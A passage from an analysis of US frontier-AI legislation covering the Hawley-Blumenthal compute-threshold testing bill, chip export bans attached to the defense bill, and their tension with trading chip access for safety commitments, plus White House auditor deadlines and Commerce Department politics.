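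The 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies most openly on compute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing or face steep daily fines. The department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If algorithms improve as quickly as even the lowest estimates suggest, models below the threshold will soon have many of the abilities it was meant to cover, and lowering it would take an act of Congress.

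None of these bills restricts a developer's access to chips. That may be reasonable for American companies, which courts can act against directly. The bills do much less about a foreign company that trains abroad and never seeks to release its model in the United States. The export rules for such a company depend on where it is based, not on what testing it does.

### Chip provisions in the defense bill

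The chip bills have a better chance of passing soon than the model bills, because Congress can attach them to the annual defense package. Besides the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, Lau and colleagues list provisions from the BLADE Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act among the language that lawmakers circulated in November. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. It would write the November rule's aim into law for China, which would remove much of the doubt about the department's authority there.

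A permanent ban would also stop a country from buying chips again once it meets the safety standards, which Belfield's scheme needs to allow. If Congress forbids the sales outright, American negotiators can't offer Chinese developers chips in return for safety tests or for withholding dangerous weights, unless Congress changes the law again.

American developers meanwhile face new safety demands that are not linked to chips. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up this autumn, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. A developer that missed the deadline would not lose its chips. The accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September also provides for outside auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary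 and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but AP found no clear consensus yet on which ideas could make it into final legislation. A law tying chip access to safety would also have to get past a president who resists limits on the industry. House Democrats are investigating the Commerce Department, which would most likely administer such a law, over whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Lawmakers had earlier criticized Lutnick for not acting sooner against Megaspeed.
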